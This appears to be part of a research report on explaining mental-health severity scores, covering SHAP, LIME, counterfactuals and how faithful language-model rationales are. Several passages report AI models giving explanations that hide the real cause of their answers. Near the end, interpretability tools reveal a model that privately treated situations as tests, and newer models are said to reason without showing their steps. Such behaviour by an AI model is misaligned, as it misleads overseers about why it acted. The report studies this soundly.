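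Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three sensible properties. First, the contributions and the starting value add up exactly to the prediction, since reasons that add up to 14 don't fully explain a score of 16. Second, a missing feature contributes zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall. But the proof assumes v is already defined, and developers can define "the score when only these features are known" in several ways.

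Calculating Shapley values requires scores for sets of features with the others missing, but most trained models can't run with a feature missing. SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the resulting scores. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so the 102 features that Terhorst and colleagues computed would give about 5 × 10³⁰ sets. Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of these and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times its distance from the average. This calculation gave the 1.7 points for one standard deviation of extra screen time.

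LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also approximates the opaque model with a simpler one. It makes altered copies of a person's data, for instance by deleting words from a transcript, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

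LIME's explanation depends on how it weights the copies. If all four combinations of Ana's two behaviours count equally, the best-fitting linear formula starts at 9.5 and adds three points for each behaviour, for a total of 15.5. If the copy with neither behaviour has almost no weight, the formula starts at 8 and adds four points for each. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the contributions need not add up to the prediction, that a badly chosen neighbourhood can capture noise, and that LIME may misrepresent strongly nonlinear models.

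### Credit, change and cause

Setting S to 0 in the formula lowers Ana's score by four points, to 12. But if she reads in the app that short night sleep contributed three points, she will probably conclude that she would have scored 13 without it. The contribution of three and the drop of four are both correct. The attribution splits the two shared points between the behaviours, whereas removing either behaviour removes both shared points. For the same reason, the drops from removing each behaviour separately add up to eight, although Ana scores only six points more than a person with neither behaviour.

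"With typical night sleep, you would have scored 12" is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a change in the input would have changed the output. The difference from an attribution matters most near a threshold. Suppose the app flags everyone who scores 13 or more. Subtracting the three points credited to sleep from Ana's score suggests that she would still have been flagged with typical sleep, but the model would have scored her 12, below the threshold.

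There are usually several counterfactual explanations for a score, so the developer has to choose which change to mention. Going out by day would also have brought Ana down to 12. She can't sleep at night while she works nights. She could go out more by day by sleeping less, which would lower her score but probably make her feel worse. A developer who searches only for the smallest change that removes the flag could easily suggest going out more.

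Changes in real life also tend to affect several inputs at once. If Ana went back to day shifts, she would sleep at night and leave the house by day, and her score would fall by six points to 10. Changing the sleep input alone would lower the score by four points, and the explanation attributes three points to short sleep.

None of these numbers measures how depressed Ana would be if she behaved differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that most attribution methods compute associations, which can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold. Even a perfect causal account of the app would explain only the app's output, so the four-point drop is no evidence that sleeping more would make Ana less depressed. Showing that would take something like a trial in which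 some people sleep more and others don't.

### Compared with whom?

Every attribution explains the gap between a person's score and a starting point that someone has to choose. The table shows how the explanation of Ana's six points changes with that choice, while the formula and her data stay the same. In the last two rows, half of all users sleep little at night and half spend their days at home, with no link between the two. The app also records phone use at night, which in these data always goes with short night sleep but isn't in the formula.

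| Ana compared with | Starting score | Short night sleep | Days at home | Phone use at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person with neither behaviour | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| night-shift colleagues, who all sleep little at night and half of whom spend their days at home | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| all users, with gaps filled from users picked at random | 12.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| all users, with gaps filled from users who match her on what is known | 12.5 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.83 |

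Each row adds up to 16, apart from rounding, and each is a correct Shapley calculation. When Ana is compared with her colleagues, her short nights contribute nothing, because all of them have short nights too. That comparison would suit her doctor, who wants to know what is unusual about her given her job. The comparison with a person who has neither behaviour suits Ana better if she wants to contest the score, because it shows the pattern that her shifts explain. If an app reports "short sleep: +3" without naming the comparison, neither of them can tell which one it used.

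The last two rows differ only in how they treat correlated behaviours. Filling gaps at random is usually called the marginal approach, and filling them from matching users the conditional approach. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The conditional approach gives Ana's phone use 0.83 points, even though the formula has no term for it, because using a phone at night is a sign of sleeping little. Ana could waste effort disputing a behaviour that the model never used.

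The marginal approach avoids that mistake, but it scores invented people who don't appear in the training data, such as someone who sleeps little at night and never touches their phone. A real model's output for such a person is more or less arbitrary, and it still goes into the average. Features taken from someone's daily routine are nearly always linked, so a developer has to choose between the two approaches.

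### When the reasons change and the person does not

Both SHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so a second run can rank the features differently. To measure how much the rankings vary, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, took 50 cases from each of four standard datasets, two of them medical, and explained each case 50 times. For each method, they counted how many features, starting from the top of the ranking, they could order reliably before the scores overlapped too much. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), SHAP's ranking was at least as stable as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. DiCE, a method that searches for counterfactuals, was much less stable than either. On one dataset, a random ranking did at least as well as DiCE in 82% of cases.

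More sampling reduces this kind of noise, and SHAP's results barely varied on two of the datasets. But a method that returns the same answer 50 times can still be misleading.

Retraining a model can change which features SHAP ranks as most important, and more sampling can't fix this. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three models to classify cancers from gene activity, each on a different split of the same data into training and test sets. All three classified the test cases perfectly, but the three genes SHAP ranked highest differed substantially between models. In a simulation with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal, a single SHAP analysis placed four of the ten in its top 12 and assigned no importance to the strongest. Averaging over many retrained models recovered eight. Xiang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when there are many correlated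 features, as there are in phone data. If Ana's app retrains its model every month, the main reason it gives for her score could change even if the score stays the same.

That average describes a whole family of models, but only one of them scored Ana. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which behaviours go with depression, but an explanation for Ana has to be faithful to the model that scored her.

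Different attribution methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Different explanation methods can also highlight different words in clinical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five categories, using one correctly classified abstract from each category. It took the 20 words each method ranked highest and, for each pair of lists, divided the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words across both. The average was 0.27, which means eight or nine shared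 words for two full lists of 20. The overlap between SHAP and LIME was slightly higher, at 0.31.

Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for general conditions, a category that covers vague complaints such as fever and fatigue. The model was also worst there, recognising only 6% of such abstracts. Five research abstracts are very little evidence, and patients don't talk like them. Still, depression seems closer to this category than to cancer, where all five methods picked out the word "metastatic", because tiredness and poor sleep fit many conditions and no single word identifies depression.

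Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions and so answer different questions. The table of Ana's scores partly supports them, but their argument doesn't cover disagreement caused by too little sampling, which is error. It also does little to help a scored person, who gets one explanation and doesn't know what the others would have been. A company could pick whichever method produces the least embarrassing reasons. Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing that people can manipulate a model to produce almost any attributions they like while hardly changing its predictions. They propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report with every attribution, which would help an auditor more than it would help Ana.

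### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of models, a developer can't use the attribution to tell Ana how her score would respond to a change, even after settling the comparison and removing the noise.

Suppose a model uses only hours of night sleep, Ana gets three hours and scores 16, and the average score is 10. The contributions have to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so sleep gets all six points, whatever the shape of the model's curve. In one such model, a fourth hour of sleep lowers the score to 15. In another, it raises the score to 17, and the score comes down only at longer durations. Both models can have the same average and give Ana the same +6, so she can't tell from that number whether one more hour of sleep would raise or lower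 her score.

The theorems extend this to many features and apply to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score in the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for these methods, any behaviour of the model near a person can occur with any attribution value. So a person who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether the score rises or falls with a feature, or whether the model responds to the feature at all.

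The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, with at least some of the comparison group lying further away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include curves made of straight pieces, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. The theorems therefore don't apply to linear models, such as the three-feature formula of Terhorst and colleagues.

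The result is also a worst-case one. It shows that nobody can rule out, from the attribution alone, that a SHAP explanation is misleading, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. That is looser than the theorem, which concerns what a reader can infer from a single attribution. The theorem also doesn't affect attribution as a division of credit, so Ana's two behaviours still get three points each.

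To test whether models trained on real data behave better than the ones in the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of numbers in tables and three of images. They checked how well SHAP and other methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the person's own data, did much better on some of the tables but were also close to guessing on images. None of the datasets concerned mental health, but features from phones also come in tables, so the results weaken the case for using SHAP to explain a score like Ana's.

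Developers can get round the theorems simply by running the model again. A developer who wants to know how Ana would have scored with typical night sleep can change that input and see the new score. In the toy model this takes one run. Real models need more, because a thorough check has to try many values. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which the output responds to small changes, without any false alarms. A computer can do that quickly for a small model. Developers therefore don't need attribution to answer the question "what would have changed it?", and they shouldn't use it for that.

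### One year, eleven patients and twelve kinds of behaviour

Schreynemackers and colleagues built models for individual patients that predicted depression scores better than the patient's own average did in eight of 11 cases. They had planned to explain the scores with Kernel SHAP, but dropped it because it assumes independent features, and theirs depended heavily on one another and on the day before.

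They sorted 130 features per person into 12 groups, such as sleep duration, heart rate variability, regularity of movement, phone calls, use of social media apps, and the sound of the voice. To measure how much a model relied on a group, they shuffled all its features together, in blocks of seven days, and checked how much worse the predictions became. They shuffled whole groups because a model that loses one measure of movement can often use another, which makes each measure look unimportant. Shuffling whole weeks keeps the links between neighbouring days. The groups also correspond to behaviour that clinicians and patients would recognise.

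The researchers explained only models that predicted later data better than the patient's own average did. Of the 15 people who enrolled, 11 had the 90 usable days needed for the analysis. For two of those 11, neither the linear nor the nonlinear model passed the test, so they got no explanation. This is a good rule, because a list of the features a model relies on looks just as convincing when the model predicts nothing. However, the test was lenient. The registered plan had required a model to explain at least 30% of the variance and have an average error of less than one point on a scale of 0 to 20. No patient's model met both requirements, so the researchers instead tested whether the improvement over the patient's average was statistically reliable, and some of the improvements that passed were tiny.

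In the linear models, regularity of movement was among the more influential measures for all but one patient. App use was prominent for one patient and heart rate variability for two others. For four patients, the linear models relied noticeably on whether data were missing. One of these patients might be told that their score rose partly because they had stopped wearing the watch, which could be a sign of withdrawal or of a broken strap. The linear models also relied considerably on calendar measures, including the number of days since the study began, probably because these reflect a slow drift in the patient's symptoms. Telling a patient that they are in their ninth month would not explain much about why they scored high today.

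The choice of model also changed the explanation. For two patients, the linear models used almost none of the behaviours, while the nonlinear models used several kinds. Both models passed for only seven patients, which is too few to tell which type gives the better explanation.

Shuffling shows which behaviours a model relied on over months of predictions. Unlike attribution, it can't divide one evening's score among those behaviours. Schreynemackers and colleagues also caution that it doesn't show what drives depression. But a patient who learns that the model depends mostly on how regularly they move can still use that to discount the score during a week in bed with flu.

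### Rebuilding the explanation for clinicians, and for the person scored

Even a sound attribution can be hard to use. *From Explainability to Action* (2025), on screening for mental illness, describes a SHAP plot or a list of LIME keywords as raw data that an expert still has to interpret. In *CHiRPE* (2026), Fong, Wang and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to interpret, with help from clinicians. Their system reads transcripts of interviews with people aged 12 to 30 and classifies each person as healthy or at high risk of psychosis.

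The interviews follow a fixed order of questions about 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. The software splits each transcript into 15 parts, one per symptom, and a language model summarises each part in the third person. A smaller language model classifies each summary, and the majority label becomes the result for the whole interview. SHAP gives each word a value for its effect on the classification, and the software averages these values by symptom and draws one bar per symptom. It also picks out the sentence that contributed most towards "high risk", and another language model turns the material around it into a short narrative with a quotation from the interview.

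Fong and colleagues asked 28 clinical experts to rate how interpretable they found each format, from 1 to 5. The usual SHAP chart of influential words scored 2.18, a transcript with coloured words 2.50, the symptom bars 3.71, and the bars together with a narrative 4.32. The questionnaire described the system as exciting and more than 90% accurate, which may have made the raters generous, but this can't easily explain why they rated some formats so much higher than others.

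These ratings measure whether the explanations make sense to clinicians, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. An automatic check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. Even a narrative that matches the interview perfectly can give a wrong account of how the classifier used it, as can any rationale in a language model's own words. The symptom bars can mislead in a subtler way, because the result comes from a majority vote. A part of the interview that points overwhelmingly to high risk can have a much longer bar than one that only just does, but both count the same. The classifier also saw only a summary of what the person said. In one example, the influential sentence begins "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems". A young person might well object to "admit" and "constantly", and may not have used either word.

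Fong and colleagues leave patients' views of the explanations to future work. Feedback on another medical tool suggests that a version for the person scored would need more than simpler language. In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) looked at comments from 44 users of an online calculator that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF. Of the 37 patients among them, 24% said they didn't understand what their results meant. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to them, given a personal detail the calculator hadn't asked for.

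This is exactly Ana's question. An attribution can't answer it, because it divides the score among the inputs that the model has, and her shifts aren't one of them. An explanation written for her would have to name the comparison, describe behaviour she can recognise, and mention important facts that the app lacks. With the toy model, it could read:

"Your score is 16. Someone who sleeps at night and goes out by day would have scored 10. The difference comes from your short sleep at night and your long days at home, and each raises the score more when combined with the other. With typical night sleep and the same days at home, you would have scored 12. This does not mean that sleeping more would improve your mood. The app doesn't know your working hours, so the score may not apply to you if you work nights."

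The message gives the result of rerunning the model rather than the three points of credit for each behaviour, because Ana would be tempted to subtract those points. To write a similar message for a real model with 130 features, a developer would first have to check that the model predicts Ana's symptoms better than her past answers do. If it doesn't, they should tell her that the app can't rate her, and leave out the reasons. If it does, they would have to group the features into recognisable behaviours, rerun the model with those behaviours changed, and confirm that repeating the sampling gives similar answers.

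## Explanations that language models write for their own ratings

A language model that rates severity from an interview or a set of posts can also explain its rating in words. The explanation can quote what the person said, and people can read it without knowing what a Shapley value is. But a language model can write a fluent, believable explanation for almost any rating.

### From a transcript to a rating with reasons

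*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The models were given transcripts of recordings in which 1,437 responders to the 9/11 attacks on the World Trade Center talked about their lives for an average of seven and a half minutes. One version of the prompt described four groups of symptoms, such as avoidance and hyperarousal, and a scale from 0 to 4. It told the model to look for each group in the transcript, give reasons that referred to the text, and then give a score. Another version asked for one total between 17 and 85, the range of the questionnaire the participants had filled in. Most of the models had been given no scored transcripts, so they relied on the prompt and whatever they had learned about PTSD from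 general text.

Developers can also train a language model on scored examples. For *DepressLLM* (2025), Moon, Lee and colleagues collected one happy and one painful memory from each of 3,699 people and trained models to predict their PHQ-9 totals. The model assigns a probability to each possible total from 0 to 27, and the software adds up the probabilities on either side of a cutoff. If 70% of the probability lies at 10 or above, the verdict is "depression". The model also writes a short explanation and lists the phrases it presents as important.

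The order of score and reasons matters because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it. Reasons written after the score can't have influenced it. Those written before it may have, but the model might have given the same score from the transcript alone.

### Support, soundness and faithfulness

Suppose Ana's app adds a spoken check-in. She says, "I've hardly slept since I started nights, and I've barely seen my friends this month." A language model rates her depression at 16 and writes, "She reports severe sleep loss and has lost contact with friends." A reader can ask three questions about that explanation.

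| Test | Question | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Did she say this? | anyone with the transcript, and Ana best of all |
| Soundness | Does what she said point to depression of this severity? | someone who understands depression and knows her circumstances |
| Faithfulness | Did these reasons produce the 16? | someone who can rerun the model or examine its internal activity |

Ana's rationale is fairly well supported, but it isn't sound, because night shifts explain both why she slept little and why she didn't see friends. It may still be faithful, meaning that the model may really have given her a score of 16 for those reasons. If so, the rationale reveals the model's mistake.

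Another user says that she cries most days and no longer enjoys anything. The model rates her at 16 too and cites both symptoms. Suppose the developer had also put her phone-based score of 16 into the prompt, and the model simply repeated it. It would have written 16 whatever she had said. The rationale still passes on support, because she did report both symptoms, and on soundness, because they are good reasons to think that she is depressed. It fails on faithfulness, because the symptoms did not determine the score, and nobody could discover this by comparing the rationale with the transcript.

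Information in a prompt can change the scores a model gives. Kaliosis and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B in its prompt that most people score between 17 and 30 and that it should give high scores only on clear evidence. Its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8. The correlation between its scores and the participants' own scores barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.452, so the instructions mainly changed how high the scores were and left the ranking of participants much as before. A rationale that listed only what the person said would omit these instructions, even though they had shifted the score by several points.

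### Correct ratings without evidence

The transcript often doesn't contain enough evidence to support a model's rationale. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a collection of depression interviews with 343 participants. For each of 2,744 participant-symptom pairs, they checked whether the dialogue contained enough evidence to say whether the person had the symptom. It did not for 82.8% of the pairs, with no usable evidence for 42.6% and only some for 40.2%.

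Their opening example is an interview in which nobody mentions sleep. A model rates the participant as having no sleep disturbance, and the rating counts as correct because it matches the questionnaire. But the rating might rest on an assumption that most people sleep well enough. If the model wrote "the participant reports no sleep problems", that would be literally true, since the participant reported nothing about sleep, but a reader would think that somebody had asked.

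A sentence about sleep may not count as evidence either. Xu and colleagues count a statement only if it is about the participant, it concerns the right period, it covers the symptom in question, and the participant hasn't taken it back. In their example, a participant says that their mother can't sleep, that they had insomnia in college, and that they haven't been sleeping well this week, then corrects "this week" to "last month". None of these four remarks is evidence about the past two weeks, but a carelessly written rationale could quote any of the first three accurately.

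In the Chinese psychiatric interviews, 74.1% of cells had sufficient evidence, compared with only 1.9% in the English interviews about distress in general. The Chinese interviews were much longer and their reference scores came from a different scale, so the difference can't be attributed to a single cause. The English interviews supply 79% of the cells, so the overall figure of 82.8% without sufficient evidence mostly reflects them. A clinic whose interviewers ask about every symptom should expect far fewer gaps.

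Xu and colleagues tested whether the dialogue supported correct ratings by running three small commercial models on 87 cells with four kinds of prompt. Depending on the model and the prompt, 69.2% to 96.9% of the ratings that matched the questionnaire lacked sufficient support in the dialogue. With the simplest prompt, each model matched the questionnaire on 52 of the 87 cells, and all three matched it on the same 42. Only eight of those 42 had sufficient evidence for the rating, and in six others the dialogue clearly contradicted it.

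Requiring a quotation didn't help, because a model can't quote evidence that the dialogue doesn't contain. The share of all ratings that were correct but unsupported was 48% to 49% with the simple prompt and 47% to 54% when the model had to cite a decisive remark first. Telling models to abstain when the dialogue was insufficient lowered the share to between 21% and 40%, but they gave only 34.5% to 67.8% of the requested ratings, and at least 69% of the correct ones still lacked support.

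These figures depend on a reference that Xu and colleagues built from the judgments of three other language models. Those judges followed the rules poorly. When the researchers planted or removed evidence, no judge gave even a third of the expected answers on any type of change, while human annotators gave 80% to 92%. Two people also labelled 120 cells without seeing the models' answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The automatic reference agreed with these human labels 76.5% of the time. Rescoring the ratings against the human labels lowered the average unsupported share only from 81.8% to 79.1%, so the main finding holds, at least for this small sample of ratings. The finding doesn't show that the models ignored evidence, because most cells had too little evidence to begin with. Xu and colleagues make no claim about how the models reached their answers.

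Accuracy on whole interviews can still be high. DepressLLM predicted whether people scored 5 or more on a questionnaire with an AUC of 0.92, using an earlier version of the same English interviews. This may be partly because people mention things associated with depression without describing their current symptoms. The phrases DepressLLM listed for these interviews included "no diagnosis of depression" and "not currently in the therapy". Treatment history helps to predict a person's score, but someone who asks why the model rated them as currently depressed might be surprised to learn that the reason was seeing a therapist.

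A rationale can also be supported by the text and still leave out much of the relevant evidence. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had mental health professionals mark the passages that indicated depression in 1,017 social media posts. Three commercial models then explained the posts. Their explanations mentioned between 45% and 62% of the marked passages, yet scored about 4.9 out of 5 for coherence. GPT-4.1, one of the models under test, assigned the coherence scores and may have inflated them. Bolegave and Bhattacharya call the overlap with the experts "faithfulness", but it measures whether a model mentions the evidence experts would use, and a model could do that without having used that evidence.

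### An audit of 359 claims about trauma

Kaliosis and colleagues checked the reasons Llama 3.1 70B gave for its ratings of 50 transcripts. Another model, GPT-5, split the reasons into 359 claims, and three trained graduate students judged each claim against the full transcript. By majority vote, 95.3% of the claims were supported. Participants had directly said 88.9%, and the students could reasonably infer another 6.4%. The students judged the inference correct in 88.6% of claims and incorrect in 11.4%.

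These results are good, and much better than EviDial would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. A model that writes freely can choose claims it has evidence for, whereas EviDial asked about eight symptoms per person whether or not anyone had raised them. An error rate of 11.4% across 359 claims is also about 41 wrong inferences in 50 rationales, so if they were spread evenly, most people would find one in theirs. At least one annotator objected to the inference in 18.9% of claims.

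The annotators also judged whether the model had rated severity too low, too high or about right, assuming its inferences were correct. In a pilot, Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.038, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kaliosis and colleagues dropped the question from the analysis. Agreement on the other two questions was moderate, with alphas of 0.424 and 0.575.

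That failure matters to anyone who asks why they scored 16 and not 6. Readers could usually agree that a person had mentioned nightmares, but not on how much severity a claim about nightmares justified, so the audit leaves the size of the score unexplained. People can learn to judge severity consistently from a whole interview. Two other graduate students practised on 70 transcripts, seeing the participant's own score after each, and then rated 187 more with near-perfect consistency (an intraclass correlation of 0.96). But their ratings correlated at only 0.44 with the participants' own scores, while GPT-5's correlated at 0.59. Better accuracy doesn't show that a rationale is faithful, and a different model wrote the rationales in the audit.

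Kaliosis and colleagues call the audit an analysis of faithfulness, but in this report's terms it tests support and soundness. They acknowledge that they did not study how the models arrive at their predictions.

Expert approval has the same limit. Moon and colleagues had two psychiatrists, both co-authors, review 16 cases in which DepressLLM was highly confident and contradicted the participant's questionnaire. Both sided with the model in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four. They found most of its explanations clinically appropriate. The psychiatrists suggested that some participants had little awareness of their own mood. That is possible, but they were reading the same memories as the model, and some of their comments point to errors in how it read them. In several cases it had given too much weight to the past. In one, it had treated sad words about a dead son as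 evidence of current depression, even though the interviewer had asked for a painful memory and such words were to be expected.

### When the interview repeats the questionnaire

Rationales look best when someone has already asked the person about each symptom. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) call this a mirror evaluation, in which the model predicts a score from answers to the same questions that define the score. They cite an earlier study in which an algorithm predicted PHQ-9 totals from people's spoken answers to the PHQ-9 questions, with a correlation of 0.73.

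Li and colleagues interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one session. The first interview covered their life history, including work, relationships, health and plans. The second went through ten yes-or-no questions about depression, and the number of yes answers became the reference score. Three language models then estimated that score from each transcript separately.

| GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, correlated with | From the depression interview | From the life history |
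|---|---|---|
| the score from the depression interview | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| the participant's own PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Rating symptoms from the depression interview was easy for the model, which only had to recognise, for example, that a person who answers yes to a question about trouble sleeping has trouble sleeping. This advantage disappeared when the ratings were compared with the PHQ-9, which the participants had filled in separately. The PHQ-9 correlated at only 0.58 with the depression interview, so 0.55 from a conversation about someone's life is a respectable result. The life history included questions about sleep and eating, but leaving out either symptom changed the correlations very little.

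Ratings in the mirror condition are easy to justify. The rationale "She has trouble sleeping, because she said yes when asked" is supported, sound and probably faithful, but it tells Ana only what she has just told the interviewer.

The life histories were harder, and they show that a supporting quotation does not guarantee a correct report. Li and colleagues' prompt told the model to find evidence from the past two weeks, rate its strength, quote the key remark, identify the interviewer's question and add a short explanation. If there was no evidence, the model had to answer no. GPT-4 Turbo had to quote a remark for every symptom it reported from the life histories, yet people confirmed only about 37% of those symptoms in the depression interview. Some of the other 63% may have been real symptoms that the person denied minutes later, but many were probably ordinary remarks about a busy or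 difficult life. Discarding the reports that the models had marked as weak raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation from 0.57 to 0.64, so even a rough rating of the evidence's strength can be useful.

### Testing whether the reasons produced the rating

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. Early experiments added misleading cues to the input. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models chose the first option more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and often gave other, plausible reasons.

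Other researchers test an explanation by returning it to the model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three formats, in which the model lists the words that mattered, blanks them out, or rewrites the text so that it should get a different label. If the explanation correctly identifies the words that decided the answer, removing them should have a substantial effect. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the rewriting test to ten open models on simple language tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. It also checks whether the rewrite is minimal, because changing every sentence would usually change the label without showing why.

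The developer can directly check the model's answer to Ana's question about what would have changed her score. For example, the model might rewrite her check-in so that she sleeps well and still misses her friends, and predict that this version would score 9. The developer can then submit that version in a fresh session. If it scores 15, the model's explanation of its own scoring was false.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that traps are becoming less informative because newer models no longer fall into them. They instead judge an explanation by how much it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In their main example, a language model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although the patients differ only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should therefore mention age.

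The experiment has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar real case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

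They measure the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of one third. The gain is zero if the explanation didn't help and negative if it made the predictions less accurate.

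In tests of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. It also supports asking the rating model for its reasons rather than having a separate language model write the narrative, as Fong and colleagues' psychosis system did.

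However, in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. The scenario supported the principle it had stated, and the principle was reasonable, but it can't have decided both answers.

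Mayne and colleagues studied the explanations models gave when predicting people's income. The explanations misled most often when education or occupation changed, and about equally often whether or not sex, race or age changed. The researchers found little sign that models mostly hide their use of sex or race, and conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. For severity ratings, that would be a more awkward failure than hiding the use of sex or race, since a model might describe its use of sleep badly because sleep matters so much to the rating.

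*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers made human participants more confident and better at predicting how it would answer new questions. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed those questions, so a single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are would be misleading.

Together these results show that rationales are not pure invention, but they don't guarantee that the rationale for any one person's rating is accurate. Mayne and colleagues' cases were short lists of facts with yes-or-no answers, and an interview is longer and vaguer. An explanation can also help predict a model's ratings without naming their real cause. If a model responds to complaints of tiredness but its explanation cites poor sleep, the explanation will still predict most of its ratings, because tired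 people usually sleep badly. The prediction will be wrong for someone like Ana if she sleeps little but doesn't feel tired.

A model's written statements about its own certainty also have a mixed record. Li and colleagues found the stated strength of evidence useful. But when Moon and colleagues kept only the cases with the highest stated certainty, performance got worse. When they instead calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible PHQ-9 totals, performance improved as they raised the confidence threshold. In their study, these probabilities were a better guide to the model's uncertainty than its written statements.

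### Reading a model's internal activity as text

A model's own account may be wrong, so an alternative is to read its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the AI company Anthropic, that translates these numbers into sentences. One copy of the language model turns the numbers into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, which penalizes descriptions that lose too much information.

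The descriptions revealed information that was missing from the models' output. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped show that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. They also revealed user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. In Ana's case, a description might show that the model had registered that she works nights, although its rationale never mentioned it.

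The description wouldn't show whether her job affected the score, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To find out, a developer would still have to change the fact and rerun the rating. The training also rewards descriptions only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the numbers, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training, but a description could still contain plausible additions.

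A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy readings and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary results, it picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms fully and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is one of the team's more successful lines of work, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey says the need for them is growing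 because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing any steps. If the same holds for severity ratings, a written rationale may cover less of what produced the score as models improve.

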